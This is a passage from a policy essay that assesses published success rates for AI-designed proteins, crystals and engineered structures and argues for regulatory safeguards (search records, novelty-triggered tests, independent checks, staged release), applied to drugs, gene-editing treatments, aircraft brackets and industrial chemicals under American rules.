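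Results from open competitions are less encouraging. In 2024 the company Adaptyv Bio invited anyone to design a binder for EGFR, a protein that many cancer drugs target. It tested 201 designs in the first round, and five bound. In the second round it tested 400, of which the laboratory could produce 378, and 53 bound (13 percent of the 400). The strongest binder was an improved version of an existing antibody, not a new design. A 2025 analysis by Max Overath and colleagues pooled 3,766 tested designs against 15 targets and found an overall success rate of 11.6 percent.

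These percentages aren't directly comparable. The targets differ, and some proteins have a greasy patch that makes them much easier to bind. Competition entrants also range from experts to beginners, while a laboratory that develops a method usually knows how to use it well. So 46 percent is probably closer to what an expert can get on a reasonable target, and 13 percent to what a mixed group gets on a single target.

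A design can also count as a success while binding rather weakly. In the RFdiffusion study, a design counted as a success if its signal at a concentration of 10 micromolar was at least half that of a known binder. The share of a target that a binder occupies at concentration $C$ is $C/(C + K_d)$, the same kind of curve as the antibody's effect in an earlier section, where $K_d$ is the concentration at which the binder occupies half of the target. If a drug reaches 10 nanomolar in the tissue, a binder with a $K_d$ of 1 nanomolar occupies 91 percent of the target, but one with a $K_d$ of 1 micromolar occupies only 1 percent. Both can pass a test at 10 micromolar. Many designs do bind tightly, and the best studies report the $K_d$ for each, which is more useful than the hit rate.

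A molecule that binds its target tightly is still at an early stage of development. It may also attach to other proteins or provoke an immune reaction, and a binding test measures neither.

### Predicted crystals

The basic question about a new crystal is whether it can exist. To find out, researchers calculate its energy and compare it with the energy of every other way of arranging the same atoms. If a mixture of two known compounds has a lower energy, the new crystal would tend to turn into that mixture. A crystal is called stable if no mixture has a lower energy.

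In 2023 Amil Merchant, Ekin Cubuk and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system that proposes crystals and predicts their energies. It found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with earlier databases. When the researchers also compared the new structures with one another, 381,000 still counted as stable. They reported a hit rate of more than 80 percent when GNoME was given the proposed structure.

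That hit rate measures how often the predictions agreed with a simulation using density functional theory, a standard approximate method for calculating the energy of electrons in a material. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the stable structures, which is encouraging because GNoME had not been given those crystals. But those are 0.2 percent of the list, and nobody has tried to make most of the rest, so the success rate in the laboratory is unknown.

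In 2024, the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed parts of the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries were close variants of known compounds, with one element swapped for a similar one.

The A-Lab in Berkeley tried to make some predicted crystals, using robots to mix and heat powders and software to identify the product from its X-ray diffraction pattern. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, or 71 percent, in 17 days.

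Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reanalyzed the data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had made no new materials. Their main objections were that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, sometimes reporting a match when the fit was poor, and that the calculations had ignored disorder. A predicted crystal may have two metals, each with its own set of positions, but in a real furnace the metals often mix at random over the same positions. The result may be an alloy that chemists have known for decades. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were known alloys of this kind.

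Ceder replied that a person could analyze the patterns better, but that the project was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defense of the robots, which did follow recipes and make powders, but it doesn't support the claim that the compounds were new. One computer program had predicted each crystal, and another decided whether the furnace had produced it. Neither handled disorder properly, so the second program could miss the first one's errors.

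MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft, proposes crystals with a requested property. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Claudio Zeni, Tian Xie and colleagues asked it for a bulk modulus, a measure of how hard a material is to compress, of 200 gigapascals. They had one of the proposed crystals made, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and its bulk modulus was 169 gigapascals, about 16 percent below the target. This is quite good for a first attempt and would help an engineer choose what to make next, but the error is larger than the 5 to 10 percent margins that EASA considers normal for structural models.

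The sample also had the same problem as the A-Lab's, because its tantalum and chromium atoms were partly mixed, whereas MatterGen had proposed an ordered arrangement. Mikkel Juelsholt argued later in 2025 that the mixed compound had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data. If so, the stiffness was a real prediction but the material wasn't new. Nobody can derive an error rate from this single sample.

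### Printed structures and a rocket engine

Engineered parts are easier to judge, because someone can press on them until they break. Published tests are scarcer than press releases, though.

In 2025, Peter Serles, Tobin Filleter and colleagues at the University of Toronto published a study of carbon nanolattices, which are frameworks of carbon struts, each a few hundred nanometers thick. Such lattices usually break at the joints, where stress concentrates. The researchers trained an algorithm on about 400 finite-element simulations and had it reshape the struts. They then printed the best shapes, baked them into carbon and crushed them. The new lattices were up to 118 percent stronger and up to 68 percent stiffer than lattices with uniform struts.

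The researchers printed the new lattices and the old ones the same way, so any weakness from the printing should affect both. Shared errors partly cancel in the same way when two diclofenac gels are compared. The search was also narrow, changing only the shape of struts in a known type of lattice. Both features make success more likely than it would be for the airliner bracket discussed earlier. The crushing test doesn't cover fatigue, and neither does the static test of the A380 wing.

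LEAP 71, a Dubai company, says that in June 2024 it fired a small copper rocket engine designed by its software, Noyron. It reports that the engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen for 12 seconds and produced about 5 kilonewtons of thrust, the weight of half a tonne. Noyron is mostly a set of engineering rules and formulas that people wrote, rather than a trained model. The firing shows that the software can design a working engine, but a 12-second test gives little evidence of how long the engine would last.

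### Where the predictions fail

| Field | Prediction that usually holds | Prediction that often fails | Time to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The molecule is tolerable in small trials | Acting on the target helps patients | Years |
| Proteins | The protein can be made | It binds the target, and tightly enough | Weeks |
| Crystals | The calculated energy is low | The furnace produces that exact crystal, and it is new | Days to weeks |
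| Printed structures | One shape is stronger than another | Largely untested: cracks and wear over long use | Minutes for strength, months for wear |

In each field, the predictions that hold are close to what the model was trained on. The training data include many measured proteins, calculated energies and simulated loads, but very few patients and few records of furnace runs that produced the wrong crystal. The failed predictions also tend to be about the outcomes people care about. For example, a high hit rate for binding is little help to a regulator who wants to know if a drug works.

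This makes it hard to apply a hit rate from one claim to another. BindCraft's 46 percent hit rate is a real achievement, but it measures binding and can't be used to calculate the chance that a designed protein will be a safe medicine.

### Results that stay unpublished

Most of these figures are probably too high, because successes are easier to publish than failures. Suppose that 30 of every 100 drugs succeed in phase 2. If companies announce every success but only half of the 70 failures, the public record will contain 30 successes and 35 failures, a success rate of 46 percent. The 2024 count included only ten results, so adding two unannounced failures would lower its rate from 40 to 33 percent.

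A favorable figure can also replace a less favorable one when people repeat a trial's results. In the rentosertib trial, the high-dose group as a whole gained 98.4 milliliters. Patients in that group who were not taking a standard medicine for lung scarring gained 187.8 milliliters, according to IntuitionLabs. *ERS Congress 2025*, a summary of a medical conference, gives a gain of 188 milliliters for "the treatment group."

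Protein papers have a milder version of the problem. A laboratory chooses its own targets and may leave out any that yield no binders. Google DeepMind reported such a failure in 2024. Its AlphaProteo system found binders for seven targets but none for an eighth, the inflammation protein TNF-alpha. Competitions avoid most of the bias because the organizer tests a fixed list and publishes every result, including designs that the laboratory could not produce.

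For crystals, publishing the data did more good than a high success rate would have. Leeman and colleagues could dispute the A-Lab's 41 compounds because Szymanski and colleagues had published the X-ray patterns. LEAP 71's engine can't be checked in the same way. Clinical trials are in between. Companies rarely release data on individual patients, but they have to register most trials before starting them. Insilico's phase 3 trial is in the public registry with its planned size and duration, so a failure would be hard to hide.

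## Which safeguards should govern AI-designed products

BenevolentAI's eczema cream failed in a trial of 91 adults, before anyone could buy it. Other companies may want to skip such tests and offer a model's prediction instead. They can point to the bus bodies, drug labels and insulin pumps for which regulators have already accepted one. The argument against extending those precedents to AI-designed artifacts has two premises and a conclusion:

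1. Regulators have accepted simulation in place of a physical test mainly where the product resembled tested ones, where a wrong prediction could do only limited harm, or where someone could still run a physical check.
2. An AI search often yields designs with none of these features.
3. Past acceptance of simulation is therefore no reason to accept it for those designs.

### What regulators were relying on

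Most of the cases fit the first premise. Patients had already taken nivolumab when FDA approved a longer interval between doses. The insulin simulator replaced only animal trials, and human studies followed. Drug impurities occur in tiny doses, and a simple assay can resolve any doubt. As Klug and colleagues note, a laboratory could physically repeat every crash that Euro NCAP currently lets carmakers simulate with dummies.

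New industrial chemicals are the exception, because EPA clears some that have none of the three features. It relies on predictions because companies do not have to test, not because its models have proved reliable. In 2005 GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that EPA's reviews gave only "limited assurance" of finding the risks before a chemical went on sale. These reviews are therefore a poor precedent for skipping tests elsewhere.

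Regulators usually accepted simulation if a product had one of the three features. Failure of the strengthened A380 wing could have killed hundreds of people, but the wing was nearly identical to one that Airbus had just broken in a physical test. An AI-designed product therefore falls outside the precedents only if it lacks all three features.

### How many AI designs lack all three features

Many AI designs are small variants of known things. The strongest binder in the EGFR competition was an improved version of an existing antibody, and many of GNoME's crystals were known compounds with one element swapped. Drugs also go through human trials regardless of how they were designed.

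The lattice example from the section on selection shows how much it helps to stay close to a known design. In that example, a search picked the lattice with the highest predicted strength out of 1,000. Its predicted strength was 146 and its true strength was 123. The model's errors on different lattices were unrelated. Suppose instead that all 1,000 are variants of one design, and that nine-tenths of the variance in the model's errors is common to all of them. The common error doesn't affect which variant wins, so selection inflates the winner's score by about 3 points instead of 23. The common error remains, but loading any one variant until it breaks reveals it.

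A design can look like a small variant and still be outside the model's domain. The airflow surrogates failed badly on cars that were barely further from the training shapes than the ones they got right. Companies may also skip physical tests that are possible. The lattice bracket is easy to test, but a company that wants to save the money will test it only if a rule requires it.

The second premise holds only in a narrower form: some products come out of a wide search, and their makers want to release them without measuring the property that matters. The solvent is the clearest example. The conclusion holds for these products, although a lack of precedent only removes one reason to trust a product and doesn't show that it is dangerous. The positive reason for suspicion is the optimizer's curse, so some of the safeguards below address selection as well as novelty.

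### Tests triggered by novelty

One safeguard is a rule that requires a company to run a physical test when its design differs enough from those already tested. Aviation has long had such a rule, based on three classes of aircraft structure. The FAA also recommends considering the consequences if a part fails, including the danger to people on board if heavy cabin equipment breaks loose.

The burden falls on the designs for which companies most want AI, since a search that stays near tested designs finds less. Nobody has a good general measure of novelty, which weakens the safeguard. Engineers can compare load paths and stresses, but changing a few atoms can turn a harmless molecule into a toxic one. A regulator can partly avoid the problem by having the company state the boundaries in advance and justify them. FDA proposed this in October for gene-editing treatments, the second of the four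 cases below.

### Hidden cases chosen by the regulator

Euro NCAP now picks some far-side crash tests at random after carmakers submit their predictions. For a product found by searching through candidate designs, a regulator could go further and draw the test cases from the company's own list of top candidates.

In the earlier search of 1,000 candidates, the model's errors were as large as the differences in true quality. If a laboratory made and measured five random candidates, the model would look unbiased, because its errors average zero. If the laboratory instead chose five from the 100 highest-scoring candidates, the predictions would be too high by about 1.2 on average, more than the model's typical error of 1. Five measurements are enough to detect a bias of that size, and they test the model on the kind of candidates the search selects.

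Physically testing a few randomly chosen cases is inexpensive for proteins and small brackets but impractical for wings. It also works only for properties that a laboratory can measure quickly, so it would not help with a solvent's effect on cancer rates. And a few random tests reveal only widespread errors. If a model is badly wrong in a tenth of all conditions, two random tests have a 19 percent chance of revealing the problem, and a regulator would need 22 for a 90 percent chance.

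### A record of the search

Suppose a company submits one candidate with a predicted quality of 4.6, along with a validation showing that the model's typical error is 1. The reviewer can't tell how much of the 4.6 is due to error. If the company also submits the scores of all 1,000 candidates, the reviewer can calculate that their variance is 2. The model's error accounts for 1 of that, so the true qualities must have a variance of about 1. The formula from the section on selection then gives 2.3 as the best estimate of the winner's quality.

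A full list of the candidates' scores is more useful than the number of candidates. The record should also include the objective that the search optimized, any earlier designs that failed a physical test, and the models used, so that a reader can see whether a model that evaluated the product also helped design it.

The closest precedent is clinical trial registration, which companies usually have to complete before a trial starts. Hardly any comparable requirements exist for design searches, and the FDA's draft guidance on AI excludes drug discovery.

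Keeping the record takes little effort, because the software can log each run. Companies will worry about trade secrets, but regulators already handle confidential data. The bigger problem is that no outsider can tell whether a record is complete, since a company could run several searches and log only the last. The variance calculation also assumes that errors have no extreme outliers, so it would miss a rare bug that adds 100 to one candidate's score.

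### A second, independent method

Two methods that rely on different evidence catch more flaws than two that share training data. The ICH M7 guideline already requires two kinds of prediction for drug impurities.

Even a fully independent second method can pass mostly flawed candidates if the search produces few sound ones. Suppose a search returns 105 promising candidates, of which only five are sound. If the second method passes all five and one in ten of the flawed ones, 15 candidates survive. Two-thirds of them are flawed, even though the method caught 90 percent of the flawed candidates.

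The company also has to hold back the second method until the search is over. If it runs all 1,000 candidates through both models and picks the one with the best combined score, the second model becomes part of the search, which then also favors candidates that this model overrates.

Building a second model from separate data can be expensive, and for some properties no separate data exist. A crude physical test is often a cheaper way to get an independent check.

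### Larger margins for selected designs

After the search was run and the struts were thinned, the lattice bracket had a predicted strength of 1.5 times limit load but a true strength of about 1.26 times. To bring the true average back to 1.5, the manufacturer would need a predicted strength of about 1.78. If strength rises in proportion to weight, that requires nearly a fifth more metal, which adds back much of the weight that the search saved.

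The FAA's factor of 1.15 for some metal parts cleared by tests alone accounts for variation in the material but not for selection. It would bring this bracket only to 1.45, and it doesn't apply to structures with several load paths, such as a lattice.

A margin corrects only the average, so about half of such brackets would still fall short of 1.5. It would not protect against an error as large as the one the Columbia engineers faced. Some properties also aren't measured on a scale, so a margin can't be added to them. For a suspect chemical, the nearest equivalent is a limit on people's exposure, like the 1.5 micrograms a day in M7.

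### Staged release, monitoring and recall

A company can release a product to a few people, watch what happens, and then widen the release. Clinical trials work this way. When a car already on sale fails a NHTSA test, the agency can start an investigation that can lead to a recall.

The size of each stage determines how rare a harm it can detect. If 300 people use a product and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 100, at the usual 95 percent confidence. With 3,000 people, the limit is 1 in 1,000. Releasing a product in stages means the company sells less at first and has to pay to monitor its users.

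Monitoring doesn't work for harm that takes decades to appear, such as cancer caused by a solvent 20 years after exposure. A recall is also no use when nobody can take the product back, as when a chemical has washed into a river or a treatment has changed a patient's DNA.

### The case against more safeguards

Delays in approving products cause harm, and for some patients they are fatal. Andrew Byrnes, who directs an FDA division that reviews gene therapies, called separate development programs for each patient-specific version of a treatment "infeasible" and "not necessary," according to Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (2026). The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Summary of “The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act”*, written for a draft bill, describes EPA's approval of new chemicals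 as uncertain, costly and an obstacle to innovation. A witness named Carey told a House hearing that companies filed 593 notices for new chemicals in 2015 and only 154 in 2025, and that innovation had moved abroad (JD Supra's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA*).

For drugs, this argument depends on whether the product works. About two-thirds of drugs that reach phase 2 fail there, and IQVIA found that AI drug programs do about as well as others. If regulators released every drug after phase 1, patients would get roughly two ineffective drugs for each effective one, and nobody would know which was which. The argument is much stronger for a child who will die within months and has no other treatment.

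For chemicals, a good part of the delay comes from the backlog at EPA. The agency had 571 submissions waiting on June 1, 2026, and was again taking longer than the 90 days the law allows, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026). That is nearly four times the number of notices filed in 2025, although the backlog also includes exemption requests and notices of new uses. GAO found that EPA's New Chemicals Division does not follow most key practices for managing the program and assessing its results, and dropping tests wouldn't fix those management problems. Higher fees may also have contributed to the fall in notices, since EPA raised them during the same decade.

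Another objection is that physical tests are few and imperfect. The FAA says that showing compliance by tests alone is impractical in most cases. A mismatch between a test and a simulation also does not always mean that the simulation is wrong. In one car that Klug and colleagues studied, the steering column collapsed by a very different amount in the sled test than in the simulation, and the way the laboratory measured the collapse affected the result. In their other comparison, technicians could not route the seat belt over the small female dummy as it was routed in the simulation. Klug and colleagues value simulation because it covers a wider range of people and crashes without more physical tests.

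Variation in physical test results is a good reason to repeat the tests and to use simulation alongside them. It is a weaker reason to release a product with no physical test. The AI's design search has already selected for good results in simulation, so even a noisy physical measurement provides evidence the search has not already selected for.

The remaining objection, which is largely right, is that rules should be neutral about who designed the product. Existing rules mostly are. The FAA classifies a bracket by its geometry, load paths and material, and a drug trial is the same for every molecule. A chemist who picks one molecule from a million with an ordinary docking program runs into the optimizer's curse just as an AI system does, and an AI system that proposes a single molecule for ordinary trials creates no special problem. A rule for "AI-designed" products would also start arguments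 about which products count as AI-designed, as zasocitinib shows. It makes more sense to base safeguards on how wide the search was, how far the result lies from tested designs, and whether anyone will measure the property that matters. Such rules would still cover many AI designs.

### Four cases under American rules

Some of the six safeguards already exist in American rules or drafts, depending on the product:

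| Safeguard | AI-discovered pill | Treatment for one patient | Aircraft bracket | New industrial chemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test triggered by novelty | Every new drug goes through trials | Going beyond a preset range needs approval (draft) | Required for new structure | Only if EPA orders one |
| Hidden cases | None | None | None | None |
| Record of the search | None | None | None | None |
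| Independent check | Trials | Tests for unintended edits (draft) | Load tests | Only if EPA orders a test |
| Margin | Dose below the harmful level | None specified | Factor of 1.5 | Limits on use, if EPA orders them |
| Staged release | Trial phases, then monitoring | Follow-up after approval (draft) | Inspections in service | None in general |

### An AI-discovered pill

Existing law mostly suffices for AI-designed drugs because it already requires clinical trials. These trials measure the outcomes that matter in people, and errors in the model that found the molecule don't carry over into their results. Their phases also already work as a staged release.

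Safeguards for AI-designed drugs have a gap before the first human trial. Since 2022, companies have been able to support that trial with computer models, and the FDA's draft guidance covers using AI to reduce the number of animal toxicity studies. If a company's toxicity model also helped pick the molecule, its prediction will tend to be too favorable, and the first independent check on it will be the trial in volunteers. The FDA could close this gap without a new law by asking for the record of the search that produced the molecule whenever a model replaces a toxicity study. It could also expect at least one physical test, for instance on human cells, whose results were not used to train the model.

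### A treatment made for one patient

In 2025 a baby known as KJ received a gene-editing treatment that doctors had made for his mutation. Nobody can run a randomized trial of a drug that fits one person. FDA's leaders outlined a route for such treatments in November 2025, and critics complained that it lacked detail, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s Bespoke Pathway To Focus on Gene Editing and RNA-Based Treatments*. The agency published a draft guidance in February 2026, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*.

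Knobbe Martens' *FDA Issues Recommendations for the Development of Individualized Therapies* lists the framework's five elements. The developer needs to know the specific abnormality that causes the disease, and the treatment has to act on that cause. Doctors need to know how the disease progresses without treatment. The developer then has to confirm that the treatment hit its target, for example that it edited the gene, and show that the patient got better.

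The draft doesn't create a new approval standard, as Ropes & Gray's *Rare Disease in Focus at FDA* (2026) explains. A developer still needs at least one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirming evidence. But the draft lets the first study in people be the main evidence, and lets that study compare patients with their own condition before treatment. This comparison is convincing if the disease always gets worse, but much less so if patients sometimes improve on their own. Ropes & Gray also notes that FDA has recently turned down several rare-disease therapies that relied on such comparisons, so it is unclear how flexible reviewers will be.

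A second draft, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), came out on October 27 and covers families of related treatments. A gene editor finds its place in the DNA with a guide, a short strand of RNA that matches the patient's mutation. Two patients with the same disease may need different guides. Under the draft, one application can cover many versions if the developer defines in advance which parts may vary and by how much. FDA calls this range the individualized feature space. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants* describes how it would work:

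- A new version inside the range counts as a manufacturing change, and the developer can add it on laboratory data without a new trial, if the existing evidence supports that.
- The developer has to assess the risk of unintended edits for every combination of guide and editor.
- Widening the range needs FDA's approval in advance, and a fundamental change may need a new application.

This is a novelty trigger with its boundary set in advance, and among current proposals it is the best model for families of AI-designed products. It also answers the objection about delay. The gene-editing company Beam Therapeutics estimates that a new version will take about 10 percent of the work of a full program, according to Nexithon Technologies, though FDA had not yet reviewed any version on this basis.

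The weak point is predicting results in patients from laboratory tests. FDA expects the versions tested in people to represent the full range, but there will be few of them. If three versions out of three worked in patients, the true success rate could still be as low as 37 percent at 95 percent confidence. A well-understood mechanism is a reason to expect a higher rate. The laboratory test of each new version adds some evidence, but only if its results have matched results in patients. MichBio notes that the draft doesn't settle this.

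Selection is a smaller problem for gene-editing therapies. A developer may use a learned model to choose the guide, but only a few guides fit any one mutation. Unintended edits matter more, because nobody can undo them. Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Safety Testing for Gene Editing Therapies* (2026) reports that in April FDA issued a draft on how to look for these edits by sequencing DNA. Sequencing is a good independent check on software that predicts where an editor will cut. According to AGG's *You Can't Call It Cheatin'*, FDA also lets developers reuse knowledge from earlier products, but at the licensing stage it wants data on the product itself, submitted directly by the applicant.

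The larger risk is that the framework spreads to diseases for which ordinary trials are possible. Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania support it for treatments that fit one or a few patients. In their comment to FDA, *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (Penn LDI, 2026), they point out that the February draft expects developers to justify why a randomized trial is infeasible, while officials have said publicly that the framework could go further. Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of FDA's drug center, said that even common diseases could qualify, according to Ropes & Gray. Using the framework for a common disease would mean skipping a physical test that could easily be run, so there would be no case for accepting less evidence. The final guidance should explicitly limit the framework to cases where an ordinary trial is infeasible.

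### A generated aircraft bracket

The lattice counts as new structure, so the manufacturer already has to test it, and no new law is needed for the first bracket.

Two practices could still weaken the tests. A manufacturer could choose the test loads with the same surrogate that guided the search, so the FAA could ask for at least one load chosen without it. A manufacturer could also rerun the search for every new load and call each result a derivative. An agreed range of strut sizes, angles and joints, tested at its extremes, would limit this much as the feature space does for gene editors, and anything outside the range would need new tests. The search record would add little for a part that the manufacturer loads to failure, but it would matter for fatigue, which takes far longer to test.

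### A new industrial material

The solvent has the least protection. EPA often gets limited information about a new chemical and may have to predict more than 150 attributes during one assessment, according to its *About Using Predictive Models and Tools to Assess Chemicals under TSCA*. If each of 150 predictions were right 99 percent of the time and the errors were unrelated, at least one would be wrong in 78 percent of assessments. Most of these errors would do no harm, but a search that maximizes predicted safety favors candidates whose errors make them look safer than they are.

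EPA also often predicts from the nearest tested chemical, which works worst for the unusual structures that a wide search can produce. The law lets EPA order tests when information is insufficient, but it doesn't require EPA to do so for a novel chemical, or require the company to report how it found the substance.

When a chemical has no close tested relative and many people will be exposed to it, the company should run a mutagenicity assay before manufacture and a second test that works on a different principle. This modest change would be the most useful one. EPA considered requiring the mutagenicity assay in 1993. Until the results are in, EPA could cap the volume. Reviewers could check the search record to see whether the company had used toxicity predictions to pick the chemical. If it had, they should give those predictions little weight.

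Exposure should help determine when physical tests are required. Supporters of the Senate bill argued at a March hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) that EPA's testing demands keep leading-edge materials out of the American market, and that Europe and Asia approve chemicals for controlled clean rooms in under three months. Their argument is reasonable for clean rooms. If a few trained workers handle small amounts in sealed equipment, a wrong prediction can do only limited harm, and regulators have reasonably accepted predictions before partly on that condition. The same reasoning doesn't extend to a solvent in household paint.

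Congress has been considering changes in the other direction. Woodruff, another witness at the House hearing, said the House draft would make it harder for EPA to get the data it needs (JD Supra). Bob Sussman, a former EPA official who now advises environmental groups, said the Senate draft would weaken independent review and add ways around it (Inside TSCA, *Senate TSCA Draft Expands New Chemical Review Waivers, Sussman Says*, 2026). The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that under the House draft, EPA would no longer have to issue an order when it identifies a risk from a new chemical.
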